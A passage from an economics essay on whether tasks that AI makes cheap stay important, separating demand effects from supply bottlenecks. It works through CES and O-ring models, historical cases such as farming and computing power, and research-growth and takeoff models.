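| 2 | 0.5 | 3.4% | 99% | 3.4% |
| 2 | 2 | 93% | 99% | 92% |

The task matters far more to production in the third row than in the second, although it ends up with about the same share of the economy (3.4% and 4.1%). Doing 1% more of the task brings a producer 0.99% more of the goal in the third row, but only 0.09% more in the second. Someone who looked only at national accounts would miss this difference. In the third row, the task has become almost the only thing that matters for producing the goal, and its share of the economy has fallen by two thirds because people don't want much more of the goal.

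The split works only if the goal stays the same in quality as well as in kind. A family that gets richer may buy ready-made meals instead of raw vegetables. Farming's share of the family's food costs then falls, and the formula counts this as a supply effect, although it is a demand effect because the family now wants a different product.

### Farming

Farming is the usual example of a sector that shrank as it became more productive. *parrotrobot's shortform* points out that more than half of the people in England once worked in farming, and only about one in a hundred does today. Figures in *Two Perspectives on Preferences and Structural Transformation* (Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi, 2013) imply that food bought in shops fell from about 21% of US consumer spending in 1947 to about 6% in 2010.

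Herrendorf and colleagues fitted a model of household choices to these data and then varied incomes and prices separately. When they kept relative prices at their 1947 level and let incomes rise as they actually did, the model still produced most of the change in shares. When they kept incomes at their 1947 level and let only prices change, the shares moved in the opposite direction from the real ones. In one version of the model, households first buy a minimum amount of food, about 80% of what they bought in 1947, and then spend only 2 cents of each extra dollar on food.

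Comin and colleagues found a similar result for 39 countries, including Ghana, Taiwan and the United States. They studied how farm employment changed relative to manufacturing employment after the Second World War. Income accounts for 98% of the change their model predicts within countries, and prices account for 2%. In OECD countries, which are mostly rich, prices account for about 13%.

It would be easy to conclude from these percentages that buyers hardly respond to prices. The equation behind them shows otherwise:

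log(Lₐ/Lₘ) = constant + (1 − σ)·log(pₐ/pₘ) + (1 − σ)(ε − 1)·log C

Lₐ and Lₘ are employment in farming and manufacturing, pₐ and pₘ are the prices of their products, and C is real consumption. σ describes how readily households switch between products, and ε describes how their demand for farm products responds to income. Comin and colleagues estimate σ at 0.57 and ε at 0.02 for the full sample. With these values, halving the relative price of farm products lowers farm employment relative to manufacturing by about 26%, and doubling real consumption lowers it by about 25%.

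So a given proportional change in price matters about as much as the same proportional change in income. Income accounts for nearly all of the shift because incomes changed far more than the relative price of food did. With AI, prices could easily change far more than incomes, since the price of a task may fall a hundredfold in a few years while average incomes rise by a few percent. If the equation still held for such a large change, a hundredfold fall in relative price would cut relative employment to about a seventh, even with no change in income. The 98% figure is therefore good evidence about farming but a poor guide to what will happen to tasks that AI makes cheap.

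Other studies give prices a larger role. Timo Boppart compared American spending on services with spending on everything else and attributed about half of the change to prices. Comin and colleagues trace the difference partly to his combining farming and manufacturing in one group, and partly to his assumption that buyers respond less and less to the price of services as the economy grows. Alder, Boppart and Mueller, in *A Theory of Structural Change That Can Fit the Data*, note that researchers disagree even on whether one stable set of preferences can explain American structural change.

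Prices and incomes are also hard to separate as causes. Better ploughs and seeds contributed to the rise in income by making food cheaper, which left families with more money for other things. The percentages measure how buyers responded, but not which inventions made them richer.

The studies attribute the fall in food's share to what households want, so the fall is weak evidence about whether farming has become technically unimportant. Farming's share of spending is tiny, but if farms in every country went back to the methods used when most English people worked on the land, a large part of today's workforce would have to return to farming, which would be an enormous loss.

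The choice between old and current task weights also affects definitions of advanced AI. As parrotrobot notes, nobody would say that farm machines do half of today's economically valuable work, although they took over what was once the main occupation. So a claim that AI can do "most economically valuable work" is ambiguous unless we know whether it refers to the economy before or after people adjust to the AI.

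### When cheapness raises spending

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons reported that Scottish ironworks cut the coal they needed per ton of iron by more than two-thirds between 1830 and 1863, but their total use of coal rose tenfold. Iron production must therefore have grown more than thirtyfold. Demand for iron grew so much that the industry spent far more on coal than before.

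Telecommunications may be a modern case. Gulf Times' *AI will not supercharge GDP growth* cites the economist Martin Feldstein's 2017 observation that smartphones had many thousands of times more processing power than the largest computers of the 1960s, yet the telecommunications sector's share of GDP had hardly changed over three decades. Since GDP grew during that time, total spending on telecommunications must have grown with it. So spending on a product can keep pace with the economy while one of its main inputs becomes almost free. This doesn't prove that cheap computing caused the increase in spending, because the sector also pays for cables, masts and engineers.

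Rivalry between buyers can also keep spending up. The same article argues that if every company uses AI to improve its marketing, their efforts cancel out and consumers gain nothing. Each company has to keep buying marketing, because it would lose customers if it stopped. Cheap marketing may therefore lead to much more marketing without making products any better.

### Tests for a particular task

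When we lack the figures to calculate both factors, we can often use a few thought experiments to tell which effect applies to a task. For each one, we have to name the goal first.

A good first test is to double the amount of the task done while keeping the goal and all other inputs the same, and estimate how much more of the goal is achieved. Buyers play no part in this test, so if there is hardly any gain, the reason must be a supply effect. A second test is to estimate how much would be lost if the task returned to its old level. The last test is to ask whether someone whose desire for the goal had no limit would still buy more of the task. If so, and ordinary buyers have stopped buying more, the ordinary buyers' behaviour is a demand effect.

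The last test is more informative if we ask how much of the next million dollars a person who wants the goal without limit would spend on the abundant task. When tasks are complements, this person would accept more of it for free, because more of it nearly always adds something.

Docking is an example from drug discovery, where the goal is to get as many drugs approved as possible. In the laboratory with fixed teams, doubling the amount of docking would raise output by half a percent, while returning to the old amount would halve output. A foundation that wanted as many new drugs as possible, whatever the cost, would therefore spend its next million on testing and trials. If the laboratory spends a smaller share on docking, that is a supply effect, because patients still need many cures and demand for new drugs has not run out.

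The answer could change if "more docking" meant docking accurate enough to prevent some failed trials, since the foundation might well pay for that first. The tests therefore have to specify whether "more" means greater quantity or higher quality.

Therapy is harder to classify. Tom Davidson used it to explain how his takeoff model deals with tasks that become cheap. He said that if AI raised the number of therapists a hundredfold, the price of therapy would fall, and the model would imply that the industry's value increased by much less than a hundredfold.

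This example is about revenue, so we can't learn much from it about how much therapy improves people's health. Suppose the goal is to reduce the number of people with depression in a city. If patients wait months to see a therapist, doubling the amount of therapy would probably help a lot. After a hundredfold increase, when anyone can have a session at any time, another doubling would probably do very little. A patient with five sessions a week gains little from a sixth, and each session also takes an hour of the patient's time, which AI can't increase. But if the city went back to the old number of therapists, the waiting lists would return.

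A health minister who wanted to end depression at any cost might first buy much more therapy than the market does, for example for people who can't afford it or don't think to look for it. If the industry's revenue stagnates while such people go without therapy, the cause is a demand effect. If some of them were still depressed once they all had a therapist, the minister would turn to medicines, housing or research, and from then on there would be a supply effect. AI therapy could go through both stages, and the industry's revenue alone would not show when it moved from the first to the second.

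Davidson has also explained the Baumol effect in his model in terms of production, where the tasks with low output are the bottlenecks. This is a supply effect, while the therapy example concerns prices and what people will pay. He can use one CES function for both because he is modeling GDP, which reflects both how producers make things and what buyers want. He uses the same kind of function for research on AI software and chips, where only the production side applies.

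The *Takeoff speeds report* describes a supply effect that limits growth. In its model, if physical capital and technology stay the same, even unlimited cognitive labour raises GDP only about fourfold, because thinking cannot replace the physical inputs to a house. The comments in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* suggest running the model with task weights from 2000 or 2010 to see whether the results change. The reviewer's reason is that some tasks, such as machine translation, may have artificially low values today because they have become so cheap and reliable.

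Both effects could explain the low value of translation. People may want only so much text from other languages, or a company that wants to sell abroad may have all the translation it can use but lack local staff and distributors. Older weights would correct for both effects at once, which would help with the reviewer's question but would not show whether better translation could still help a company enter a foreign market.

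### Where the boundary lies

The distinction looks less sharp when applied to households. A family turns ingredients and cooking time into meals, much as a laboratory turns docking and testing into drugs. If ingredients become cheap but the family buys few extra ones because nobody has time to cook, that could be described as either a demand effect or a supply effect.

We have to choose a goal before we can classify an effect as demand or supply. If the goal is meals at home, the family's shortage of time is a supply effect, because they would like more home cooking but can't produce it. If the goal is whatever the household buys, then ingredients compete with restaurant visits and ready-made food, and the family's choice among them is a demand effect. The facts are the same in both cases, so two people who disagree about the classification may only have different goals in mind.

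Statistics on household spending raise the same problem. A cotton shirt can count as one manufactured product, or as a combination of raw cotton from a farm, factory work and the services of a shop. Herrendorf and colleagues classified American household spending both ways. When they classified it by finished product, they estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.85 in households' preferences, and income explained most of the change in spending shares. When they divided it by what each sector contributed, the estimated elasticity was 0.002 and prices mattered much more.

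The elasticity of 0.002 probably reflects how goods are produced as well as what households prefer. Few people buying a shirt think about the mix of factory and shop work behind it. They choose a shirt, and how shirts are made and sold largely determines how much cotton, sewing and retail work they get with it. If 0.002 measured only taste, it would mean that households hardly ever accept more factory work in exchange for less shop work. Reading it that way would partly mistake a supply effect for a demand effect.

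Demand effects disappear if we define the goal broadly enough. If the goal is human well-being, then food, music and medicine are all inputs to it, and a person's preferences become part of the production function. Even satiation then counts as diminishing returns, because another meal adds nothing to the well-being of someone who has eaten enough. The distinction between demand and supply effects is therefore useful only for goals narrower than everything people care about. Drug discovery and military strength are such goals, although a government may at some point stop wanting more military strength.

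Funding for even a narrow technical goal depends on what people outside the laboratory want. Companies look for drugs that patients or insurers will pay for, and governments fund projects that ministers and voters support. If progress became so cheap that sponsors were content with what they had, they might cut the research budget. This demand effect on research as a whole would lower D in the formula, but it would not by itself change how docking and trials combine to produce a drug.

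Sponsors can also change which tasks matter. Suppose a government moves research funding from a common heart condition to a rare inherited disease. Trials for the rare disease may have to be smaller because few people have it, and more of the budget may go to genetics. Trials then make up a smaller part of its research spending, but their importance for either disease has not changed. To avoid counting this as a supply effect, we have to calculate cost shares separately for each disease.

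The size of the budget can also affect cost shares. A small laboratory may spend almost everything on software because it can't afford even one trial, while a large company runs dozens of trials at once. If sponsors cut a large budget to a small one, docking's cost share could rise even though no technique has changed. Comparing cost shares at two dates is therefore most informative when the budgets are similar, or when the mix of tasks doesn't depend much on the budget.

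## The argument that a bottleneck task stays important when AI does it far better

An actor with a narrow goal, such as a drug company or an army, may want far more of it than it has. Someone who expects AI's strengths to keep mattering to such an actor can argue from three premises:

1. The actor is nowhere near having enough of the goal.
2. Doing more of the task, or doing it better, keeps raising output of the goal over the whole range of improvement that AI will reach.
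3. Other inputs don't hold the goal back first, or better work on this task also makes those inputs go further.

If all three hold, AI's advantage at the task keeps producing progress or power, even after AI has become far better at it than the best people.

This conclusion allows the task's output elasticity to fall, as long as the elasticity stays large enough for further improvement to be worth having. It also applies only to tasks that are bottlenecks at the start, not to the many others that AI will do cheaply.

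A plausible example is predicting, before any clinical trial, whether a molecule will harm patients or fail to help them. Drug companies and patients want many more working drugs than exist. About 90% of the molecules that enter trials fail, and better predictions would let companies reserve trials for more promising ones. Docking more molecules with today's scoring methods fits the argument's premises less well, because it adds candidates for the same number of trials.

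### How late the fall comes

In the laboratory with two fixed teams, screening and testing started level, and a hundredfold improvement cut the output elasticity of screening from 50% to 1%. A real bottleneck starts further behind. Keep the same formula, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5 and equal weights, but let the task start at a tenth of the level of the other work:

Y = 2 / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂), with x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 1

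Output is 2/(10 + 1), or about 0.18, and the output elasticity of the task is 10/11, or 91%. Nearly everything depends on it.

A tenfold improvement brings the task level with the other work. Output rises 5.5-fold and the elasticity falls to 50%. Another tenfold improvement raises output 1.8-fold and leaves the elasticity at 9%. By then output is ten times its starting level, and further improvement in the task can't raise it beyond eleven times. So the task does become unimportant at the margin, but only after improvements to it have produced most of the possible gain in output.

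The table repeats the calculation for stronger and weaker complements.

| σ | Elasticity at the start | Elasticity after a tenfold improvement | Elasticity after a hundredfold improvement | Output multiplied by, first tenfold | Second tenfold | Third tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 99.5% | 50% | 0.5% | 7.4 | 1.3 | 1.002 |
| 0.5 | 91% | 50% | 9% | 5.5 | 1.8 | 1.09 |
| 0.8 | 64% | 50% | 36% | 3.7 | 2.7 | 2.0 |

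When σ is 0.3, improving the task is extremely valuable until it catches up with the other work, and nearly worthless soon afterwards. When σ is 0.8, the value of improvement has no such turning point, and even the third tenfold improvement doubles output. Whether the second premise holds therefore depends on how far behind the task starts, how much AI will improve it, and how strongly it complements the other work.

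When money can buy more of a task, the task's share of the budget can indicate how far behind it is. In a laboratory that spends its money well, a task with an elasticity of 91% takes up 91% of spending. With the numbers above, one unit of that task must cost a hundred times as much as one unit of the other work, or the laboratory would have bought more of it. A task that takes up 2% of such a budget is not a bottleneck of this kind. But no salary will produce a hundred times as many people who can guess correctly how an unfamiliar disease works, so that kind of insight could take up a small part of the budget and still be a bottleneck.

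If the laboratory can move its money between tasks, the elasticity falls even later, because the laboratory can spend what it saves on this task on more of everything else. Making the task a hundred times cheaper then raises output about thirtyfold instead of tenfold, and the elasticity is still 50%. The elasticity falls to 9% only after a ten-thousandfold improvement.

### Quality instead of quantity

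These calculations treat a better AI as one that does more of the same work. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, studied production in which the quality of the work matters. He named his model after the seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. Expected output is:

E(y) = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B

There are n tasks, each done by one worker. The term k is the amount of capital, α is its exponent, and B is output per worker with one unit of capital when nobody makes a mistake. Each q is the average fraction of the product's maximum value that remains after a worker does that task. A q of 0.95 can describe someone who ruins one product in twenty, or someone whose work always takes 5% off the value.

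Because the qualities multiply, a 1% rise in any one of them raises output by 1%, however good the work already is. Each task's output elasticity therefore stays at 100% instead of gradually falling as in the table above. Within a single production process, more workers can't make up for lower quality. In Kremer's example, two mediocre chefs can't replace one good one.

Quality has a ceiling, though, because no product can keep more than 100% of its value. If people already do a task at a quality of 0.95, a machine that never errs raises output by about 5%, however superhuman it is in other respects. If people do it at 0.1, the same machine raises output tenfold. Choosing molecules for clinical trials is close to the second case, since only about a tenth of them succeed. Perfect choices could yield up to ten times as many approved drugs from the same number of trials. The real ceiling is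 probably lower, because some trials fail when researchers have misunderstood the disease and no molecule aimed at their target would have worked. Under Kremer's formula, each 1% improvement in the choice of molecules yields 1% more drugs until quality reaches the ceiling, and further improvement yields no more.

The two models also give different results when machines take over most of a process. In slides for a talk in May 2026, Charles Jones argued that making 17 out of 20 links in a chain infinitely strong can have modest effects. In a CES function with 20 equal tasks and a σ of 0.3, unlimited output of 17 tasks slightly more than doubles total output. In Kremer's model, if people do all 20 tasks at a quality of 0.9, doing 17 of them perfectly raises output sixfold, from 12% of the maximum to 73%. Small errors in many tasks compound into a large loss, so removing most of them helps a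 lot even if people still make the rest.

Two papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) extend the O-ring model to automation. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, let a worker divide a fixed amount of time between tasks, so that a machine that takes over some of them leaves more time for the others. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, goes through a version in which the quality of each task is proportional to the time spent on it. Suppose the worker used to do all n tasks at quality q₀, and machines take over k of them at quality θ. Then:

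output after / output before = (θ/q₀)^k × [n/(n − k)]^(n−k)

If machines take over five of a job's ten tasks and do them exactly as well as the worker, the worker has twice as much time for each remaining task and does it twice as well, so output rises 32-fold (2⁵). Even if the machines were only half as good as the worker, output would not fall. A 1% improvement in how well a machine does one task raises output by 1%, as in Kremer's model.

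The 32-fold rise assumes that doubling the time spent on a task always doubles its quality, which can't be true of work that is already nearly faultless. Under Kremer's quality ceiling of 1, a worker who did the five remaining tasks at 0.9 could raise output by at most 69% by doing them perfectly. The more reliable result is that automating one task changes the value of automating the others. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that firms may adopt machines for several tasks at once even when the machines improve smoothly, and that indices which add up AI's effects task by task will overstate how many workers it displaces.

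Payrolls don't record these changes well. *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation* (Gans, 2026) shows that jobs with the same wage bill can differ in hours and task mix, even when the same AI has taken over the same part of the work. A constant cost share may therefore hide a change in which task limits output.

Even strict complementarity doesn't guarantee that returns to better AI fade steadily. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026) model production as a sequence of steps needed in fixed proportions. AI can carry out several neighbouring steps as an unbroken chain, so if a step lies between two that AI does well, a firm may give it to AI even though people do it better. In their model, returns to better AI can rise as well as fall, much like the "J-curve" in which a new technology's benefits arrive late. An improvement that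 brings little today may therefore be one of several that together let AI take over a whole series of steps.

### Computing power as a historical test

Calculation has become cheaper faster than any other task. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, measured how much the extra computing power improved results in five fields. For each field, they collected data on the performance and computing power of programs, and fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power. A straight line means that every tenfold increase in computing power brings the same gain in performance.

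| Field | Observations | Gain from ten times the computing power | Share of the variation in performance that computing power explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Temperature forecasts, three days ahead | 22 | Error smaller by a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 94% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points on a 100-point accuracy scale | 87% |
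| Oil exploration by BP | 33 | Success rate of exploratory wells higher by 43 percentage points | 85% |

(Elo is a rating system for players. 242 points are about half the gap between a chess master and a grandmaster.)

The evidence is strongest for chess and weather. For protein folding, the team reviewed about 200 papers but could work out the computing power of only five systems. For oil, they had planned to study four companies, but two had too few data points and Chevron's figures varied implausibly, which left only BP. BP's wells also became harder to find, by 14 percentage points a year at a constant level of computing power. Because BP's computing power grew steadily over the same period, the two effects are hard to separate, and the 43 points are a rough figure.

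The last column measures how closely performance followed computing power. It doesn't show how much of the improvement computing power caused, since algorithms improved during the same years. Thompson and colleagues cite a finding that a modern chess program would have reached world-champion strength on a 1994 personal computer, several years before IBM's Deep Blue did so with vastly more hardware. Their case for causation rests on experiments by engineers. American weather forecasters, for instance, test the value of a faster computer by letting a calculation run for two hours instead of one and checking whether the forecast improves. The Deep Blue team expected about 200 Elo points from each tenfold increase in speed, close to the 242 in the table.

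On the supply side, these results support the second premise with a qualification. Chess programs used about 100 million times as much computing power in 2019 as in 1957, and the American weather service's computers became nearly a trillion times as powerful between 1956 and 2017. More calculation kept helping over these ranges, but each additional unit helped less. Thompson and colleagues fitted a production function with a constant elasticity and found elasticities between 0.02 and 0.11, so ten times the computing power improved the measured result by only about 5% to 29%. Computing power still drove much of the progress, because it grew 38% to 145% a year while most other inputs hardly grew. A task with a tiny output elasticity can therefore dominate progress if AI improves it fast enough.

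The size of these elasticities also depends on the units in which we measure the goal. An Elo rating is itself a logarithmic scale. The expected score of a player rated d points above the opponent is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A program with a 242-point lead scores about 80%, so its odds of winning are roughly four to one. Each tenfold increase in computing power therefore multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by four. The elasticity with respect to computing power is 0.05 for the rating but about 0.6 for the odds of winning, and it stays at 0.6 as long as the straight line holds. The second figure is the relevant one for someone whose goal is to beat a rival.

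Spending on chess computers shows a demand effect. The cost of the hardware peaked in 1996 and 1997, when Deep Blue played the world champion Garry Kasparov, and has fallen since. Programs kept improving, and by 2021 the best was rated 665 points above the highest human rating ever. More computing power would have made them stronger, but few people would pay millions of dollars for a stronger program once an ordinary one could beat everyone. Oil companies, by contrast, still often drilled dry wells, and they bought supercomputers more powerful than those of the national weather service. They had good reason to, since about 70% of wells succeed with three-dimensional models of the rock, compared with 30% to 35% without them.

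### Why people are not 100 million times more productive

Charles Jones draws a more pessimistic lesson from the same history, pointing out that 100 million times more transistors have not made people 100 million times more productive.

This comparison rules out an output elasticity near 1, but computing could still be important with a much smaller one. With an elasticity of 0.05, a 100-million-fold increase in computing power raises output 2.5-fold, and with 0.11 it raises output 7.6-fold. The computing power used by chess programs increased by about that much as they went from beginner level to far above the world champion. So Jones's observation and the five case studies are compatible.

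Jones's explanation is about supply. Computers invert matrices at enormous speed, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. There is no such delay in chess, because the rules fix the problem in advance, and little in weather modelling, because the model solves much the same equations every day. The five fields are therefore favourable cases for computing power, and a scientist who spends most of the week deciding what to calculate would have gained less from it.

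Jones and Tonetti report that computers' share of income in American private business rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. They take this as a sign that σ is below 1, since the share shrank while computing power grew enormously.

The direction of the change supports them, but its size suggests that complementarity is weak. If computing has become a hundred times cheaper relative to everything else since 2000, a σ of 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use in their main calculations, would have reduced the share from 4.3% to about 0.2%. The actual fall to 3.0% fits a σ of about 0.92. The hundredfold figure is cautious, since Thompson and colleagues found that the cost of computing for chess improved by about 48% a year.

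Their model can reconcile the two numbers. The σ of 0.3 applies to a fixed list of tasks, while computers have kept taking over new ones. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87% of their growth in total factor productivity (output relative to the labour and capital used) up to 2023. The exact percentage is uncertain because they asked ChatGPT to research which tasks machines had taken over, a step they call "heroic". But the estimate fits the history of computing, in which faster payroll calculations soon stopped mattering much and new uses such as films and maps kept computers valuable.

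The income share, like semiconductors' share of GDP, can't separate demand effects from supply effects. The case studies are more informative here because each measures a goal directly.

### Objections and replies

Actors whose demand seems unlimited sometimes stop wanting more, as the sponsors of chess computers did. This is common among consumers. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* gives an example in which writing a hundred times faster only doubles the size of the economy, because people also want buildings, health care and education. Imas describes a calculator factory where a new technique makes each of ten workers ten times as productive. If customers want no more calculators than before, nine of the ten workers lose their jobs.

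Unlike chess, most research has no finishing line. A company that has cured one disease can turn to another, and a state with a rival can't decide alone how much military strength is enough. But changing the target can change the bottleneck. The task that held back the first cure may be easy for the second, so always wanting more cures doesn't keep any particular task important forever. The first premise is most likely to hold when the goal is broad enough to remain unmet and narrow enough to keep depending on the same task.

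A critic of the second premise can point out that σ may be low. Jones and Tonetti chose 0.3 partly because a review of many studies found about that value for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. Other recent estimates lie between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti regard all of these as upper limits for σ among tasks, because the estimates include the effect of firms handing tasks over to machines. If σ is 0.3, a bottleneck task that has caught up with the other tasks loses nearly all its importance at the margin by the time it has improved another tenfold, and AI could improve some tasks far more than that.

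One reply is that these figures come from whole industries and may not hold inside a laboratory. Complementarity also changes over time. Coey notes that recordings are now a good substitute for a live string quartet, Baumol's best-known example of work that can't become more productive. If AI can do a task almost without limit, people have a strong reason to look for ways to use it in place of what is scarce, for instance by simulating an experiment instead of running it.

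A weakness of this reply is that simulating experiments is arguably a different task from the one that AI first made cheap. Counting every new use as the same task would leave almost no evidence that could refute the second premise. If only the original use counts, the premise is well supported until the task catches up with the other work, but doubtful for large improvements beyond that point.

The third premise is the most open to challenge, because every process has inputs that AI can't multiply. Conversable Economist reports a calculation by Charles Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19%. In the CES function, that result corresponds to a σ of about 0.2 if AI supplies unlimited cognitive labour. With a σ of 0.5, GDP would double, which is still a very small gain from an unlimited input. The same post lists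 land and natural resources among the things AI will not create, and the pace of organisational and political change as another possible limit.

The computing power needed for experiments may be such a limit in AI research. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that if experiments are the bottleneck, a laboratory should run copies of an AI researcher only if their ideas are better than the best human's, because the copies would use computing power that experiments need.

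That exception is the best reply to the objection. When trials or experiments are scarce, more proposals add little, but better proposals make each trial count for more. Suppose that improving a task by 1% makes the other inputs go δ percent further, and let e be the ordinary output elasticity of the task. With two kinds of input and constant returns to scale, the full effect on output is:

total elasticity = e + (1 − e) × δ

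As the task becomes abundant, e falls toward zero, but the total never falls below δ. If δ is 0.3, a 1% improvement still raises output by at least 0.3%, however good the AI already is. That is a large effect compared with the 1% elasticity of screening in the laboratory with fixed teams.

The value of δ can't stay the same forever, because better choices save an input only by avoiding waste. If nine out of ten trials fail today, perfect predictions would produce up to ten times as many successes from the same number of trials. After that, the number of trials limits progress again, and better AI can speed up drug discovery only by making trials shorter, smaller or unnecessary.

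## Research progress and the tasks AI does not yet do well

Researchers have automated parts of their own work for decades. Aghion and colleagues give as examples typing papers, fetching material from libraries, ordering supplies, analysing data and solving equations. Deciding what to study and what the results mean has probably not sped up nearly as much. So their rule that economic growth depends on what is essential and hard to improve may also apply to the production of ideas.

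In their model, the yearly advance in technology is A^φ × R. Here A is the level of technology and R is the amount of research done. The exponent φ is positive if past discoveries make new ones easier and negative if they make them harder. R is a CES combination of research tasks with an elasticity of substitution (σ) below 1. When machines are plentiful at every task they can do, it simplifies to:

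R = S × h^(−1/(1−σ))

S is the number of researchers and h is the share of tasks that only people can do. When σ is 0.5, halving h quadruples R. R doubles because people have twice as much time for each remaining task, and doubles again because the automated tasks no longer limit it. More or better machines increase R further only if they reduce h.

If φ is below 1, a single wave of automation speeds up discovery without permanently raising the growth rate of technology, but steady automation keeps that rate higher. If AI takes over 5% of the remaining human tasks every year and σ is 0.5, R grows by about 11% a year even with no additional researchers. The long-run growth rate of technology is the growth rate of R divided by 1 − φ, or about 5.5% a year if φ is −1.

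Aghion and colleagues assume that σ is below 1 partly because the alternative seems implausible. If σ were above 1, research could proceed without researchers, and accumulating machines would be enough to produce explosive growth under fairly general conditions.

### Share of tasks, productivity and bottlenecks

Benjamin Jones (not Charles Jones) models a laboratory that has a fixed budget and spends each dollar where it buys the most progress. People can do every task and machines can do some, but the laboratory uses a machine only where it does more work per dollar than a person. "Machines" includes microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators as well as AI. The effect of better AI depends on three things: the share of tasks that machines do, how productive they are at those tasks, and how strongly the tasks hold one another back, which σ measures.

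In his main example, machines do half of the tasks and take up a third of the budget, which is roughly the share of research spending in rich countries that doesn't go to wages. He sets σ at 0.5. These numbers imply that machines are already four times as cost-effective as people at the tasks they do. Suppose machines become λ times as productive and also take over some human tasks, so that people keep a fraction k of the tasks they used to do. Progress then speeds up by a factor of:

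[(2 − k)/(3√λ) + 2k/3]^(−2)

The first term in the brackets comes from the machines' tasks and the second from people's tasks. Before any change, k and λ are both 1, the terms are 1/3 and 2/3, and the factor is 1. If machines become infinitely productive at their present tasks, the first term falls to zero and the factor is (2/3)^(−2), or 2.25. The table gives other cases.

| Human tasks that machines take over | Machines as productive as now | 10 times as productive | 100 times as productive | Productivity without limit |
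|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 14 | 59 | 225 |
| All | 2.25 | 22.5 | 225 | no ceiling |

Research speeds up much more when machines both become more productive and take over human tasks than when they do only one. If people kept all their tasks, even infinitely productive machines would little more than double the speed of progress. Machines that took over every task at today's productivity would also little more than double it. A hundredfold rise in machine productivity combined with the takeover of 90% of human tasks would make progress 59 times as fast.

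The first row is too optimistic for AI, because much of laboratories' non-wage spending goes to buildings, materials and instruments. If AI does half of the machines' tasks, even infinite productivity at those tasks makes progress only 1.44 times as fast.

Jones takes the phrase "marginal returns to intelligence" from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who proposed asking how much being smarter helps with a task and what other factors become limiting. In the model, the return to a small improvement in machine productivity equals the machines' share of the budget, which is Hulten's theorem applied to a laboratory. At the start, a 1% improvement speeds up progress by about 0.33%. After a hundredfold improvement at the same tasks, another 1% adds only about 0.05%. But if machines have also taken over 90% of the tasks humans were doing, another 1% adds about 0.49%. AI can therefore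 stay important by taking on new kinds of work, even as its old tasks matter less.

Amodei has also imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies of an AI working at 10 to 100 times human speed. In Jones's example, even an unlimited number of such geniuses can't speed up progress tenfold until AI takes over slightly more than half of the tasks that people now do. If most of those tasks require manual or laboratory work, the tenfold speed-up won't happen.

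### How strong the bottlenecks are

These results depend heavily on σ. Jones's main evidence for a value of 0.5 is a study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated how strongly the weaker members of a team hold back its work in hundreds of scientific and technological fields. The estimates of σ were below 1 in every field and about 0.5 in the median field. But the study compared teams of different people. Even if a strong scientist can't make up for a weak co-author, cheap data analysis might still make up for scarce experiments.

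He also argues from experience, much as Charles Jones does with transistors. Inverting one large matrix by hand would take him a lifetime, and his computer does it in a minute, yet economists don't understand the economy millions of times better. But this is weak evidence about σ if the task had a small weight to begin with. Even with σ at 1, a five-millionfold improvement in a task with a weight of 2% raises output by only about 36%.

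Jones suggests a more direct test, in which researchers who design AI benchmarks would split a research project into its tasks, vary how much work goes into each, and measure the effect on the result. This would give an estimate of σ for that field, and σ may well differ between fields. He expects superintelligent AI to speed up pure mathematics and software design enormously, because they consist almost entirely of thinking, and to speed up drug development and particle physics much less.

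### Research and GDP in the Full Takeoff Model

Tom Davidson built such differences into his Full Takeoff Model in 2023. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, it has three CES functions, one for goods and services, one for research on computer hardware and one for research on AI software. Each combines physical capital, human labour and AI labour. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, capital does 50% of the tasks that produce GDP, 30% of those in hardware research and none of those in software research. (For software, computing power for experiments takes the place of capital.)

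If AI automates a fraction x of the tasks in one of these functions, output rises by a factor of between 1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)³, ignoring capital. The lower figure is the gain described earlier, when people move to the remaining tasks and AI only keeps pace with them. The upper figure applies when AI labour is unlimited and σ is 2/3, Davidson's best guess. Automating half of the tasks therefore multiplies output by 2 to 8, and automating three quarters multiplies it by 4 to 64.

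Because capital matters less in research, AI starts to drive research before it drives the rest of the economy. Davidson illustrates this with a simpler version of the model in which σ is 1 and AI labour doubles or triples every year. In this version, AI adds more to the growth of both software and hardware research than rising human investment does once it has automated about 25% of the cognitive tasks. The threshold is about 45% for spending on computer chips, which follows GDP in the model. He expected bottlenecks to raise these thresholds somewhat.

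The contrast is much larger when cognitive labour is unlimited. This raises GDP only about fourfold if capital and technology stay fixed. In a summary for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson estimates about sixfold for GDP and roughly a hundredfold for hardware research, but calls both figures wild guesses.

He defended the contrast with a thought experiment in which billions of copies of the smartest people run on computers at a hundred times normal speed. He thought they could speed up research a great deal, but couldn't raise GDP nearly as much if they had to supply people with goods and services using today's technology.

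We can check how much of the contrast comes from each assumption. If fixed capital does a share α of the work, unlimited cognitive labour raises output in a CES function by at most a factor of:

α^(−σ/(1−σ))

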